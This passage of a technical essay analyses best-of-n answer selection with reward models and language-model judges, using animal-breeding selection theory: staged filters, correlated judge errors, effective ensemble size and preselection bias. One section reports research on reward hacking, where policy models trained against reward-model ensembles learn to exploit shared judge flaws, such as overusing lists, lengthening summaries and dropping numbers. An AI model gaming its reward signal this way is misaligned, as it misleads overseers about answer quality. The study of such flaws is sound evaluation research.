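These results depend on assumed accuracies, and edits are either right or wrong instead of varying along a normal curve. The price of 9 cents per finalist is also an average. The model reads much of the same code however many finalists there are, so adding one probably costs less than that, which would be a reason to judge even more of them. But a long list might make the model less accurate, in which case fewer would be better.

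A second, independent judgment of the three finalists would cost about 26 cents per problem, less than an eleventh edit. It could also be worth more than that edit by making the judging more accurate, since the system achieves only half of the possible improvement from selection.

Staged selection hardly improves the result at the actual prices, but it would help more if the prices were reversed. Suppose an edit costs 9 cents and judging one costs 36 cents. The best plan within the same budget is then to write about 27 edits and judge four, for a gain of about 1.38. Writing eight and judging them all gains only 1.08, so staged selection improves the result by more than a quarter.

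### When testing a candidate costs more than writing it

In program search, testing a candidate program often takes longer than writing it. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to write many versions of a program and builds new versions from the most successful ones. Writing a version may take a minute, while a thorough performance test can take hours.

Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends three levels of checks. The evaluator first looks for syntax errors and security violations without running the program's main code. It then verifies that the program works correctly before measuring its performance. If a program fails the first check, the evaluator doesn't run the expensive tests.

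*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives exact numbers for a similar search, which used the open-source program OpenEvolve to find instructions for a language-model judge. OpenEvolve tried each candidate twice on a single example. Those scoring above 0.01 went on to a full evaluation, with five runs on each of 15 examples. The first stage takes two runs and the second takes 75, so the first stage saves computation if it rejects more than about 3% of candidates.

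That threshold rejects little except broken instructions. A stricter one would save more, but two runs on one example are a noisy basis for rejecting anything else. When nearly every failure is obvious, a lenient check that takes very little compute can be worth having even if it doesn't show which of the remaining candidates is best.

Like a veto, a strict pass mark can discard useful information. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* advises developers to report the share of tests a program passes, so that AlphaEvolve can build on a program that passes four out of five.

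### Stopping weak answers early

When generating answers is the main expense, a system can save money by stopping weak ones before they are finished, much as breeders discard some hens early.

*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that starts far more answers than the computer's memory could hold at full length. When memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the unfinished answers and the system drops the lowest-scoring half. The rest continue until memory fills again or they end. The system then returns the finished answer with the highest score.

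Stopping low-scoring answers early works only if early scores predict final ones. In one example with 1,000 answers, the eventual winner ranked high after 256 tokens (short pieces of text). Stopping every answer that scored lower than the winner at that point would have saved 85.5% of the tokens. In practice, nobody knows that early which answer will win, so a real system has to use a fixed rejection rate or some other rule.

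With one pair of models, ordinary best-of-n needed 16 to 32 processors to match the reward score this method achieved with one. GPT-4-Turbo also compared the chosen answers with those from best-of-120. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won.

| Answering model | Best of 3,840 | Early rejection on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 69% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 74% |
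| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 53% | 56% |

Early rejection saved less compute with Llama-3-8B-Instruct than with the other two models, because its shorter answers left less time for rejection. The reward model stayed the same throughout, so the saving came from writing fewer complete answers rather than from using a judge that needed less compute.

Other systems check individual steps instead of whole answers. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) describes one that solved 55.2% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark with an average of 44.8 calls to a verifier, a model that checks reasoning. With 64 calls each, best-of-n solved 42.4% and beam search, an older method that also keeps the most promising partial solutions, solved 51.8%. Most of the improvement over best-of-n therefore didn't depend on the new way of allocating calls.

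### Expensive judges that add little accuracy

A last stage that needs a lot of computation is hard to justify if one that needs far less is nearly as good. *HSRM* (2026) describes a small reward model that uses the answering model's internal calculations, which the computer has already stored, instead of processing the answer's text again. On school mathematics problems, it selected answers about as well as a verifier with 7 billion parameters when the answering model was large. It needed roughly 100,000 times less computation per answer, so a developer has little reason not to score every finished answer.

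Scores that take little computation can also be useful in an index, even when they perform poorly on their own. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025), a small verifier chose worse answers than a simple vote, which picks the most common final answer. Combining the verifier's scores with the vote improved results on a mathematics competition by up to 5.1% with 2% more computation.

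*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tests a much larger difference in price. A cheap verifier checks whether documents support a claim and sends the 29.9% of claims for which its confidence is lowest to a leading language model. The combined system costs 61 times as much as the verifier alone, which implies that the leading model costs about 200 times as much per claim as the verifier. Staging therefore costs about 70% less than sending every claim to the leading model.

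But the combined system was only 0.83 percentage points more accurate than the cheap verifier, with an uncertainty range from 3.4 points worse to 4.9 points better. It wrongly approved 19% of unsupported claims instead of 23%, a difference that was statistically significant on one test but not another. Whether this justifies the price depends on how much harm a wrong approval does.

### A fair test of staged and combined selection

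None of these comparisons shows which method is better for the same money. Ehrlich and colleagues compared several ways to choose from the same edits, but did not test an index that combines test votes with model judgment. Sun and colleagues measured computing costs carefully, but used one reward model at every stage. In the document studies, extra depth often changes both the cost and the weight given to the retriever.

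A direct test would use tasks whose answers can be checked reliably, such as programming problems with thorough hidden tests. Researchers would generate perhaps 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts. They would score every answer with two signals, one that takes little compute and one that takes much more, and record the compute used at each step. They would repeat the scoring with the second signal several times to measure its noise.

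With this complete record, researchers could replay any selection plan without running the models again. Some plans would score fewer answers on both signals and choose by the best index. Others would score more answers on the signal that takes less compute and send only a fraction to the judge that takes more. Each staged plan would need two versions, one that ranks the remaining answers on the last score alone and one that uses the index. Researchers would choose the weights and cut-offs on one set of prompts, then compare the true quality of the selected answers on another, using the same total compute for each plan, including the compute for writing the answers.

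Replaying the plans at different prices would also show when the best method changes. The research would be expensive because it requires expensive scores even for answers that a staged system would discard. Without those scores, though, nobody can tell how many good answers the first cut removed.

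## What happens when reward signals share errors

Most calculations so far assumed that two signals make independent errors, but reward models trained on similar data by similar methods may make correlated errors. Breeders face the same problem with animals that grow up together.

### Litter-mates

Piglets from one litter resemble each other partly because they share genes and partly because they share a sow, her milk and a pen. The animal-breeding textbook page *5.11.1 Importance of common environment*, from Groen Kennisnet, therefore splits the variance of a trait into genetic differences, the common environment and everything else. The first two are hard to separate because the animals that share the most genes usually share a litter too.

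Ignoring the common environment makes a trait look more heritable than it is. For one pig breed in Groen Kennisnet's *5.11.2 Examples of common environmental effects*, the estimated heritability of daily weight gain falls from 0.09 to 0.06 when the calculation includes the litter, which accounts for 0.11 of the variance.

Suppose a breeder uses this trait to compare families, weighing many piglets from one litter of each. Full siblings share half the genetic variance on average, so genetic differences between families account for 0.03 of the total variance, while the effects of sharing a litter account for 0.11. Weighing more piglets averages out individual variation but reduces neither of these. Even with unlimited piglets per litter, only 0.03/0.14, or 21%, of the variance between litter averages is genetic. If the breeder instead moved ten siblings at birth to ten different sows, the share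 would be 24%, which is higher than any number of piglets from one litter could give.

### The effective number of judges

The same arithmetic applies to an ensemble of reward models or language-model judges. Suppose J judges each have error variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors is J × v for the judges individually, plus ρ × v for each of the J × (J − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by J² gives

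**error variance of the mean = v × (1 + (J − 1) × ρ) / J**

Independent judges would give v / J, so the ensemble is worth

**effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)**

Five judges with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent judges. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many judges the developer adds.

| Error correlation | 3 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | Unlimited judges |
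|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

With five judges as noisy as signal A, an error correlation of 0.5 lowers the best-of-16 gain from 1.40 to 1.06, not far above the 0.88 from a single judge.

### Shared error in the two-signal example

Signals A and B have error variances of 3 and 1. Suppose these totals stay the same but part of the error is shared, for instance because both signals score confident-sounding answers too high. If the shared error has variance 0.5, the covariance between A and B rises from 1 to 1.5, and the best index gives A a fifth of B's weight instead of a third. Adding A to B then improves the best-of-16 gain by only 0.03, down from 0.09. If the shared error has variance 1, it makes up all of B's error, so A is B plus extra noise and its best weight is zero.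 A developer who kept the old weights of one to three would do worse than with B alone.

Staged selection also loses gain. The table uses the same plan as before, which keeps one answer in sixteen from a large pool after first cutting the pool to the quarter that scores best on A.

| Variance of shared error | Index of A and B on every answer | Filter on A, then rank by the index | Filter on A, then rank by B |
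|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 1.43 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 1.38 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

Scoring every answer on B alone gains 1.39 in all three cases. The staged plans use a quarter as many measurements on B, and they gain more than 1.39 when errors are independent but slightly less when errors are shared.

The losses look small because the table shows only true quality, and not the shared error that the selected answers also carry. Shared error raises both scores exactly as quality does, so under the normal model selection increases both quality and shared error, in proportion to their variances. When the shared error has variance 0.5, the answers that survive the filter on A are 0.64 better than average and have a shared error of 0.32. After the second stage, which ranks by the index, they are 1.38 better and have a shared error of 0.69, because the second stage favours the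 same errors as the first. Changing the weights, the cut-offs or the order of the stages cannot alter this two-to-one ratio of quality gain to shared error.

### Why agreement between judges proves little

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) split each judge's error on an answer into a part shared by all the judges and a part specific to that judge. Averaging the judges' scores reduces only the judge-specific part. Disagreement, measured as the variance of the judges' scores for one answer, also reflects only that part.

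When the judges are equally noisy, the error variance of their mean plus their average disagreement equals the error variance of one judge. For example, if five judges each have an error variance of 1 and their errors are independent, their average disagreement is 0.80 and the error variance of their mean is 0.20. If their errors correlate at 0.9, the disagreement falls to 0.08 and the error variance of the mean rises to 0.92, so the judges agree more but their mean is much less accurate.

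This is why the uncertainty-weighted score misses errors that every judge makes. Disagreement can also be harmless. If one judge scores all the answers to a prompt a point higher than the other judges do, disagreement rises but the ranking stays the same.

A cleverer analysis of the scores cannot recover the shared error either. Suppose every judge gives long answers an extra point. Long answers may really be a point better, or all the judges may overrate them by a point. Both explanations predict exactly the same scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that any pattern attributed to true quality can be attributed to shared error instead without changing any score. To tell the two apart, a developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as answers that someone has checked, or an assumption about how the errors arise. The pig breeder has the same difficulty if every family occupies exactly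 one litter.

If the candidate with the highest ensemble mean score wins, its error can't be greater than the largest error among the K candidates. If the errors of the ensemble mean have variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected largest error is at most √(2v ln K), so the winner's score overstates its quality by no more than that on average. An error common to every candidate for the prompt adds to the overstatement but doesn't affect the choice. The bound on regret, the quality lost by missing the best candidate, is twice as large, because the winner's error may be high while the best candidate's error is low.

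These bounds are loose. For five judges as accurate as signal B with an error correlation of 0.5, v is 0.6. With 16 answers, the bound on overstatement is 1.82, compared with 0.84 under the normal model, and the bound on regret is 3.65, about ten times the normal model's 0.37. The bounds are more useful for comparing risks. Going from 16 answers to 256 raises both bounds by 41%, while adding an unlimited number of similar judges lowers them by only 9%.

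The bounds also hold when earlier scores determine what to try next, but only if the errors stay centred on zero and keep the same tails throughout the search. Repeated training against the same judges can break that condition, because the model may learn to write the kinds of answers the judges overrate.

### Testing the theory on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested these results first on artificial data and then on real reward models. The test on artificial data covered 120 combinations of ensemble size, error correlation and number of candidates, with 50,000 prompts each. No average exceeded its bound, and regret never rose above 12% of its bound.

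The first real test used five reward models built on three families of language model, with a reward model from a fourth family as a proxy for true quality. Two very small language models wrote up to 32 answers to each of 200 test prompts. The table compares a single reward model with an ensemble of four when choosing from 32 answers.

| Answering model | Judges | Effective number | Overstatement of the winner | Regret |
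|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 1 | 1.0 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 4 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 1.0 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

Adding three judges was equivalent to adding about half an independent judge. It cut overstatement in the scores by 33% and 46%, but it improved the choices less, cutting regret by 10% and 16%. The test used only one ensemble of four, so it can't separate the effect of having more judges from the effect of which judges they were.

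A second test fixed that problem by trying all 31 combinations of the five judges on school mathematics problems, where true quality is whether the answer is correct. SmolLM2-360M again wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems, 120 of which served as the final test. Using all five judges instead of one reduced overstatement and increased the share of problems with a correct choice by 2.8 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.3 to 5.8).

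No other way of combining the scores differed reliably from the plain mean, which chose a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Taking the minimum score, penalizing disagreement between scores, and using weights based on the errors' covariances each reached 10.8%, while a method that models hidden causes of shared error reached 9.2%. A perfect selector would have reached 37%. The answering model got only about 3% of its attempts right, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference between methods.

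### The problem of measuring quality with another judge

In the first test, a reward model stood in for true quality. Researchers estimate each judge's error by subtracting the reward model's score from the judge's score, so any error in the reward model appears in every judge's estimated error, exactly as a shared error would. This inflates the estimated variance of the shared error by the variance of the reward model's error, so the figure of 1.5 effective judges may be too low.

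Afrin and Shihab propose a correction that uses two stand-ins for true quality, called anchors. They estimate each judge's errors once with each anchor, then calculate the covariance between the two sets of estimates. If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, they add nothing to the covariance on average, so it reflects only the judges' errors. Breeders use the same principle when they compare relatives raised in different litters, where a resemblance is evidence of shared genes because the relatives did not share a litter.

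The correction worked on artificial data, where the true error variance of the ensemble mean was 0.625. As the noise in the anchor grew, the single-anchor estimate rose from 0.62 to 1.63, while the two-anchor estimate stayed at 0.62.

Real anchors were less reliable. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as anchors, with eight answers per prompt. The models' rankings correlated at 0.42 on the mathematics problems but at −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the estimated regret of the same choices was 4.0 with one anchor and 7.3 with the other. Coding tests might have provided a more objective anchor, but none of the answering model's programs passed.

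They also tried to turn the two-anchor estimate into a guaranteed limit on errors for the mathematics problems, using exact answers as one anchor and a reward model as the other. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, compared with a typical estimated variance of 0.017. The limit held in all 855 cases they calculated, but it was too wide to rule anything out. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs. A developer can still use checked answers to estimate shared error, but a small set won't support a strong guarantee.

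### Evidence from 2023

The limits of ensembles were visible when developers first used them against overoptimization. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained language models from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the model's starting values and the sample of text it learns from. They then made five reward models from each language model, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 per task and model size.

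The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their choices differed much more. When picking the best of 16 answers, two reward models built on different pretrained models disagreed more than half the time.

This suggests that an ensemble should vary the first stage of training (pretraining) as well as the last, and the results supported that. The team used best-of-n to choose summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model compared each with a summary written without selection. It preferred the chosen summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in their final training, and 90% with an ensemble whose members differed from pretraining onwards. The last ensemble costs much more to build because it requires pretraining several models.

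Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared flaws, which became obvious when the team trained answering models on their scores. The share of an assistant's replies containing lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the answers people preferred contained them. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the team rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made errors easier to avoid. In each case, all the reward models gave the change higher scores, so averaging them did not prevent it.

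Coste and colleagues were more optimistic that year, but they used labels from a larger reward model, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks. An evaluation can also miss errors that the evaluator shares with the ensemble. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, and it detected less overoptimization than a general language model that was not trained on those data.

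### Error correlations measured since 2025

Models from different companies can make very similar mistakes, so using them instead of different random seeds may add less variety than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one collection of benchmarks, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two models have no publicly known connection. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes.

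Two models can make the same mistake because they resemble each other or because the question has one very tempting wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates these causes by comparing each pair of models with a baseline from the other models' wrong answers to the same question. For a developer selecting answers, both count as shared error, because adding more models to the vote doesn't remove either.

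In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how often judges err together when choosing the better of two answers. They compared small open models with leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions.

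| Source | Models | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Ten judges built from five small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |

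The last effective number follows from the formula. For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors.

These figures don't all apply equally to reranking, where the errors that matter are those among answers to the same prompt. Hossain and colleagues' task is the closest, because each item is a choice between two such answers. In forecasting and sentence judgments, the correlation arises partly because some questions are harder than others, but difficulty was not the main cause in the nine-judge study. Even with difficulty accounted for, independent judges would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The actual panel reached 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

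When the judges all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their average error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.9.

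A majority vote can even do worse than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Mixing strong and weak judges produced more independent errors. The errors of a leading model and a small open one correlated at only 0.07. When Hossain and colleagues added five small judges to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and majority-vote accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models from different companies still did better on their own, at 93.3%. A plain vote gives a judge that is right two thirds of the time as much influence as one that is right nine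 times in ten, so it wastes some of the extra information. On a harder set of safety comparisons, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

An average correlation can also mislead when only some of the judges share a weakness. Hossain and colleagues simulated this by reversing the reference labels on up to a fifth of the comparisons, so that judges biased towards one answer position were counted as wrong. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the formula's estimate of the number of independent judges rose from about three to six, but the majority's decisions became less reliable. Developers should therefore look at which judges fail together on checked answers, as well as at the average correlation.

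### Choosing a later stage that errs differently

A second signal's overall accuracy matters less than its accuracy on the answers that the first signal gets wrong. Suppose a developer already uses signal B and can add a second judge that is just as accurate, but whose errors correlate with B's at 0.5. The mean of the two has 0.75 times the error variance of B alone. Signal A has three times the error variance of the second judge, but its errors are independent of B's, so an optimally weighted index of A and B also has 0.75 times B's error variance. The two additions are equally useful, and the less expensive one is the better choice.

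If a second judge is as accurate as the first and their errors have correlation ρ, adding it helps as much as adding an independent judge with (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times the error variance. At ρ = 0.8, that is nine times the first judge's error variance. A rough check that works differently can therefore be a better last stage than a stronger model of the same kind. Examples include running a program on real inputs and comparing a factual claim with a source document.

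Checks that look different can share errors. In CodeMonkeys, the same model writes the edits and the tests. If it misreads the description of a software problem, it may write a wrong edit and also write tests that the edit passes. The earlier calculation for that system assumed independent errors, so it probably overstates the value of judging more finalists. Tests from the project's own programmers would be less likely to contain the same misreading.

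Dairy breeders get this kind of independence from a progeny test. They may first choose a young bull because his mother gave a lot of milk, but part of her yield could be due to a well-run farm. Recording more of her milk on that farm would repeat the error. The progeny test measures the milk yields of the bull's daughters on many other farms, so good management on his mother's farm can't raise them. The test takes years and costs far more than looking up the mother's records.

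## How an early filter changes what later signals can do

Breeders evaluate a young bull by his daughters, in a progeny test, only if he passed an earlier cut based on his mother's milk. The bulls that pass differ from each other less than all the bulls born, so the progeny test has smaller differences to detect. Likewise, a second-stage judge in an AI pipeline sees only the answers that passed the first stage. A signal's accuracy depends on the group of candidates it is used on, so an earlier filter can change that accuracy.

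### Pearson's formulas

Karl Pearson worked out the size of this change in 1903. Suppose a selector keeps every candidate whose score S lies above a cut-off u, in standard deviations. The filter removes a share c of the variance of S:

**c = i × (i − u)**

Here i is the selection intensity. Keeping the best half gives c = 0.64, the best quarter 0.76, the best tenth 0.83 and the best hundredth 0.90.

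Any other quantity X, such as true quality or a second signal, has a part that S predicts and a remainder. If everything is jointly normal, the remainder is independent of S and the filter leaves it alone. Only the predictable part shrinks. The notes by Dekkers, in *Impact of Selection on Genetic Variance*, give the results in a form that works for any pair of quantities X and Y:

**new var(X) = var(X) − c × cov(X, S)² / var(S)**

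**new cov(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) − c × cov(X, S) × cov(Y, S) / var(S)**

If S is the score whose accuracy is in question, the two formulas combine into

**new accuracy = r × √((1 − c) / (1 − c × r²))**

Cochran's 1951 paper tabulates how an index's accuracy falls among the candidates it has selected. An index with an accuracy of 0.80 among all candidates has an accuracy of 0.63 among the half it ranks highest and 0.48 among the top tenth.

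Those figures apply to reusing the same index. A later signal with independent errors loses much less accuracy. In the two-signal example, true quality has variance 1, and signals A and B have independent errors with variances of 3 and 1. The table gives each score's accuracy among the answers that pass a filter on A.

| Kept on A | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Accuracy of the best index of both |
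|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Best half | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Best quarter | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Best tenth | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

When the filter keeps a quarter of the outputs, A loses almost half its accuracy and B loses about 5%. B becomes slightly less accurate because the filter removes 19% of the variance in true quality but none of B's error. The standard deviation of true quality also falls from 1 to 0.90. With both losses, one standard deviation of selection on B adds 0.60 to true quality instead of 0.71.

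### How a sound judge comes to look harmful

Filtering on a combined score can make uncorrelated scores negatively correlated among the survivors. Suppose answers earn 1, 2 or 3 points each for helpfulness and clarity, and all nine combinations are equally common, so the two scores are uncorrelated. A selector who keeps only totals of 5 or more keeps three combinations: 3 and 3, 3 and 2, and 2 and 3. Any surviving answer with 2 for helpfulness must have 3 for clarity, and the correlation among survivors is −0.5.

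Dekkers describes how, in genetics, selecting parents on the sum of two unrelated genes' effects makes those effects negatively correlated among the chosen parents. Under the normal model, keeping the best tenth of outputs on the sum of two uncorrelated, equally variable signals produces a correlation of −0.71 between the signals among the outputs kept.

This can invalidate an audit in which a developer filters on the plain sum A + B, then has experts label the surviving answers to find out which signal is worth keeping.

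| Kept on A + B | Correlation of A with B | Correlation of A with quality | Correlation of B with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Best half | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Best quarter | −0.31 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Best tenth | −0.46 | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| Best hundredth | −0.64 | −0.16 | 0.44 |

Among the best tenth of answers, A seems useless for predicting quality, and among the best hundredth, answers with higher A scores are worse on average. A itself has not changed, but an answer with a very high A score could pass the filter with a mediocre B score, and B is the better guide to quality.

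A developer who trusted the negative correlation in the last row might start subtracting A. On unfiltered answers, 3B − A has an accuracy of only 0.50, compared with 0.76 for the best index, A + 3B. Filtering on the plain sum makes the distortion worse because it gives the noisier signal too much weight. If the developer had filtered on the best index instead, A's correlation with quality would never turn negative, but it would still be only 0.15 among the best tenth.

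Comparing signals one at a time can also mislead after a filter on a single signal. Among the quarter of outputs that score highest on B, B's accuracy is 0.44 and A's is 0.41. The two signals look almost interchangeable, but B should still get three times A's weight.

### Keeping the earlier scores

The weights stay the same because selecting on a set of signals doesn't change the regression of true quality on all of those signals, a result that Cochran also gives. For example, a filter that uses only A and B keeps either all or none of the answers that score exactly 2 on A and 1 on B. If it keeps them, their average quality is the same as before. In every row of the last table, a regression of quality on both signals together would give the original weights of 1/7 and 3/7, apart from sampling error.

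Breeders still need to know how much a second round of selection will achieve, and E. P. Cunningham described a way to estimate this in 1975. The breeder starts with the table of variances and covariances, subtracts Pearson's correction for the first-stage index from every entry, and uses the adjusted table for the next stage. *Multistage Phenotypic Selection Indices*, part of the documentation for the breeding software selection.index, gives the method in matrix form, but it takes the second-stage weights from the original table and uses the adjusted table only to calculate accuracy and gain.

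This is consistent with Cochran's result, because the second index there includes all the first-stage traits. Solving the equations with the adjusted table would give the same weights, but the accuracy changes. The part of true quality that the full index fails to predict has the same variance before and after selection, a result that Dekkers credits to Henderson. In the two-signal example, this variance is 3/7, or about 0.43. After a filter on A that keeps a quarter of the outputs, the variance of true quality is 0.81, so the squared accuracy of the index is 1 − 0.43/0.81, or 0.47, and its accuracy is 0.69.

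If the scores on A are discarded after the filter, later estimates of the survivors' quality will be too low. For unfiltered answers, the right estimate of quality from B alone is half of an answer's lead over the average B score. The quarter that survive the filter on A average 0.64 above the unfiltered mean in both true quality and B score. Halving their lead on B gives 0.32, so the estimate is too low by 0.32 standard deviations on average. An index that includes A does not have this bias. The survivors average 2.54 above the mean on A, so the index gives (2.54 + 3 × 0.64)/7 = 0.64, which matches their average true quality.

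This bias matters when the system compares survivors with answers that did not go through the same filter, or when it checks the estimate against a fixed standard before returning an answer.

Dropping the earlier scores can also change the best weights for the remaining signals. One of Dekkers' examples combines an animal's own record with the average record of five full siblings. Before any selection, the best weights are 0.41 and 0.37. After breeders keep the best 5% of parents, families differ less, and the weights become 0.39 and 0.27. If the index also includes the parents' estimated merits, on which the breeders selected, the weights don't need to change.

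### What breeders found after preselection

Dairy breeders met this problem on a national scale when they began choosing young bulls by their DNA. Only the chosen bulls had daughters, and the standard evaluation used pedigrees and daughters' records but not the DNA scores. It relied on the assumption that young bulls are, on average, midway between their parents in quality, which fails when only the best son in each family remains.

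In *Accounting for genomic pre-selection in national BLUP evaluations in dairy cattle* (2011), Patry and Ducrocq measured this bias in a simulation based on the structure of the French Holstein population. When the evaluation ignored the initial selection on DNA scores, it underrated the selected bulls by 0.15 to 0.34 genetic standard deviations. Adding the selected bulls' DNA scores made the estimates more accurate but left a significant bias. The bias disappeared only when the rejected bulls' DNA scores were added too.

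In the two-signal example, the survivors' A scores were enough because the average of the whole pool was known. Anyone who has to estimate that average from the data also needs the rejected candidates' A scores, because without them there is no way to tell that the survivors' scores are unusually high.

The repair also depends on a good first score. For foot angle, a trait with low heritability, Patry and Ducrocq compared DNA scores worth as much as 10 and 26 daughters' records:

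| DNA score worth | Bulls kept | Bias, first cut ignored | Bias, all bulls' DNA scores included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 daughters | 10% | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| 10 daughters | 25% | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| 26 daughters | 10% | −0.34 | −0.02 |
| 26 daughters | 25% | −0.21 | −0.01 |

Newer evaluations combine DNA, pedigree and performance records in a single step. Jibrila, ten Napel and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the impact of preselection on subsequent single-step genomic BLUP evaluation*, simulated a breeding programme with 16,000 animals per generation. They kept 10% of males and 15% of females based on DNA scores, deleted all data on the rejected animals, and re-evaluated the rest with their own performance records. The bias never exceeded 0.04 genetic standard deviations. This is consistent with the French result, because the single-step evaluation still had the survivors' DNA and the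 earlier generations' records used for the first cut.

Accuracy fell sharply all the same. The predicted column below applies Pearson's formulas to the accuracy of the first cut and is approximate.

| Heritability | Final accuracy without a first cut | Predicted after the cut | Found after the cut | Gain without a first cut | Gain with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 1.53 | 1.48 |
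| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 1.46 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 1.38 | 1.26 |

Much of the fall in accuracy is Pearson's effect, which occurs because the survivors are more alike. The rest probably comes from having performance records on only about an eighth of the generation, which leaves less information about each animal's relatives. The gain fell by only 3% to 9%, because much of it came from the first cut. Final accuracy alone would therefore make the programme look much less successful than it was.

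The choice of first signal matters more when the goal has several parts. *The Effect of Preselection on the Level of Bias and Accuracy* (de Hollander, Chu and colleagues, 2024) simulated broiler chickens bred for body weight, weight gain and efficient use of feed. Keeping the heaviest 10% of males and 30% of females brought faster progress in weight but clearly slower progress in the other two traits. It also distorted later estimates of weight, so that a difference of 1 between two birds' estimates corresponded to a true difference of only 0.81. When 20% of males and 60% of females were kept, the true difference was 0.97. Preselecting on an index of all three traits largely avoided both problems.

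The final evaluation in that study used every chick's weight, so keeping the first score is not a complete safeguard in practice. This may be partly because only the preselected birds had DNA readings.

Most of this evidence comes from simulation because breeding programmes nearly always preselect, which makes data without preselection hard to find, as Jibrila, Vandenplas and colleagues (2022) explain in *Impact of genomic preselection on subsequent genetic evaluations with ssGBLUP*. Masuda, VanRaden and colleagues (2018) offer indirect support from real herds in *Differing genetic trend estimates from traditional and genomic evaluations of genotyped animals*. Among preselected American Holsteins, they found lower genetic trends in milk, fat and protein with the traditional evaluation than with the single-step one. Preselection bias would produce this difference, but without an unselected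 comparison group, the trends cannot prove that it did.

### Survivors don't follow a normal curve

Pearson's formulas give the right variances after one cut, but a variance doesn't describe the shape of the remaining distribution, which has no lower tail and a long upper one.

Suppose a selector keeps the best half of a pool on some score, then wants the best 2% of the survivors on the same score. A normal curve with the survivors' mean and standard deviation puts the cut-off at 2.04 standard deviations above the original average, but 4.2% of the survivors lie above that point, about twice as many as intended. The same curve gives a final selection intensity of 2.26, while the true value for keeping the top 1% of the original pool is 2.67. The error is largest when the two stages use the same score. With a filter on A followed by ranking on B, where the scores correlate at only 0.35, the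 normal approximation gives the correct total gain, 1.40, to two decimals.

The widely used breeding program SelAction had a related error. According to *Modeling Multi-Stage Selection* (Su and Dekkers, 2019), it calculated the variances left by selection as if the last stage were the only one, and so predicted too little progress. Su and Dekkers instead used calculations for a normal distribution cut off at every stage. A selector who wants to assume that scores are normally distributed can at least test that assumption first, as Cerón-Rojas and colleagues did with graphs and statistical tests on their second-stage scores.

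### Judges validated on unfiltered answers

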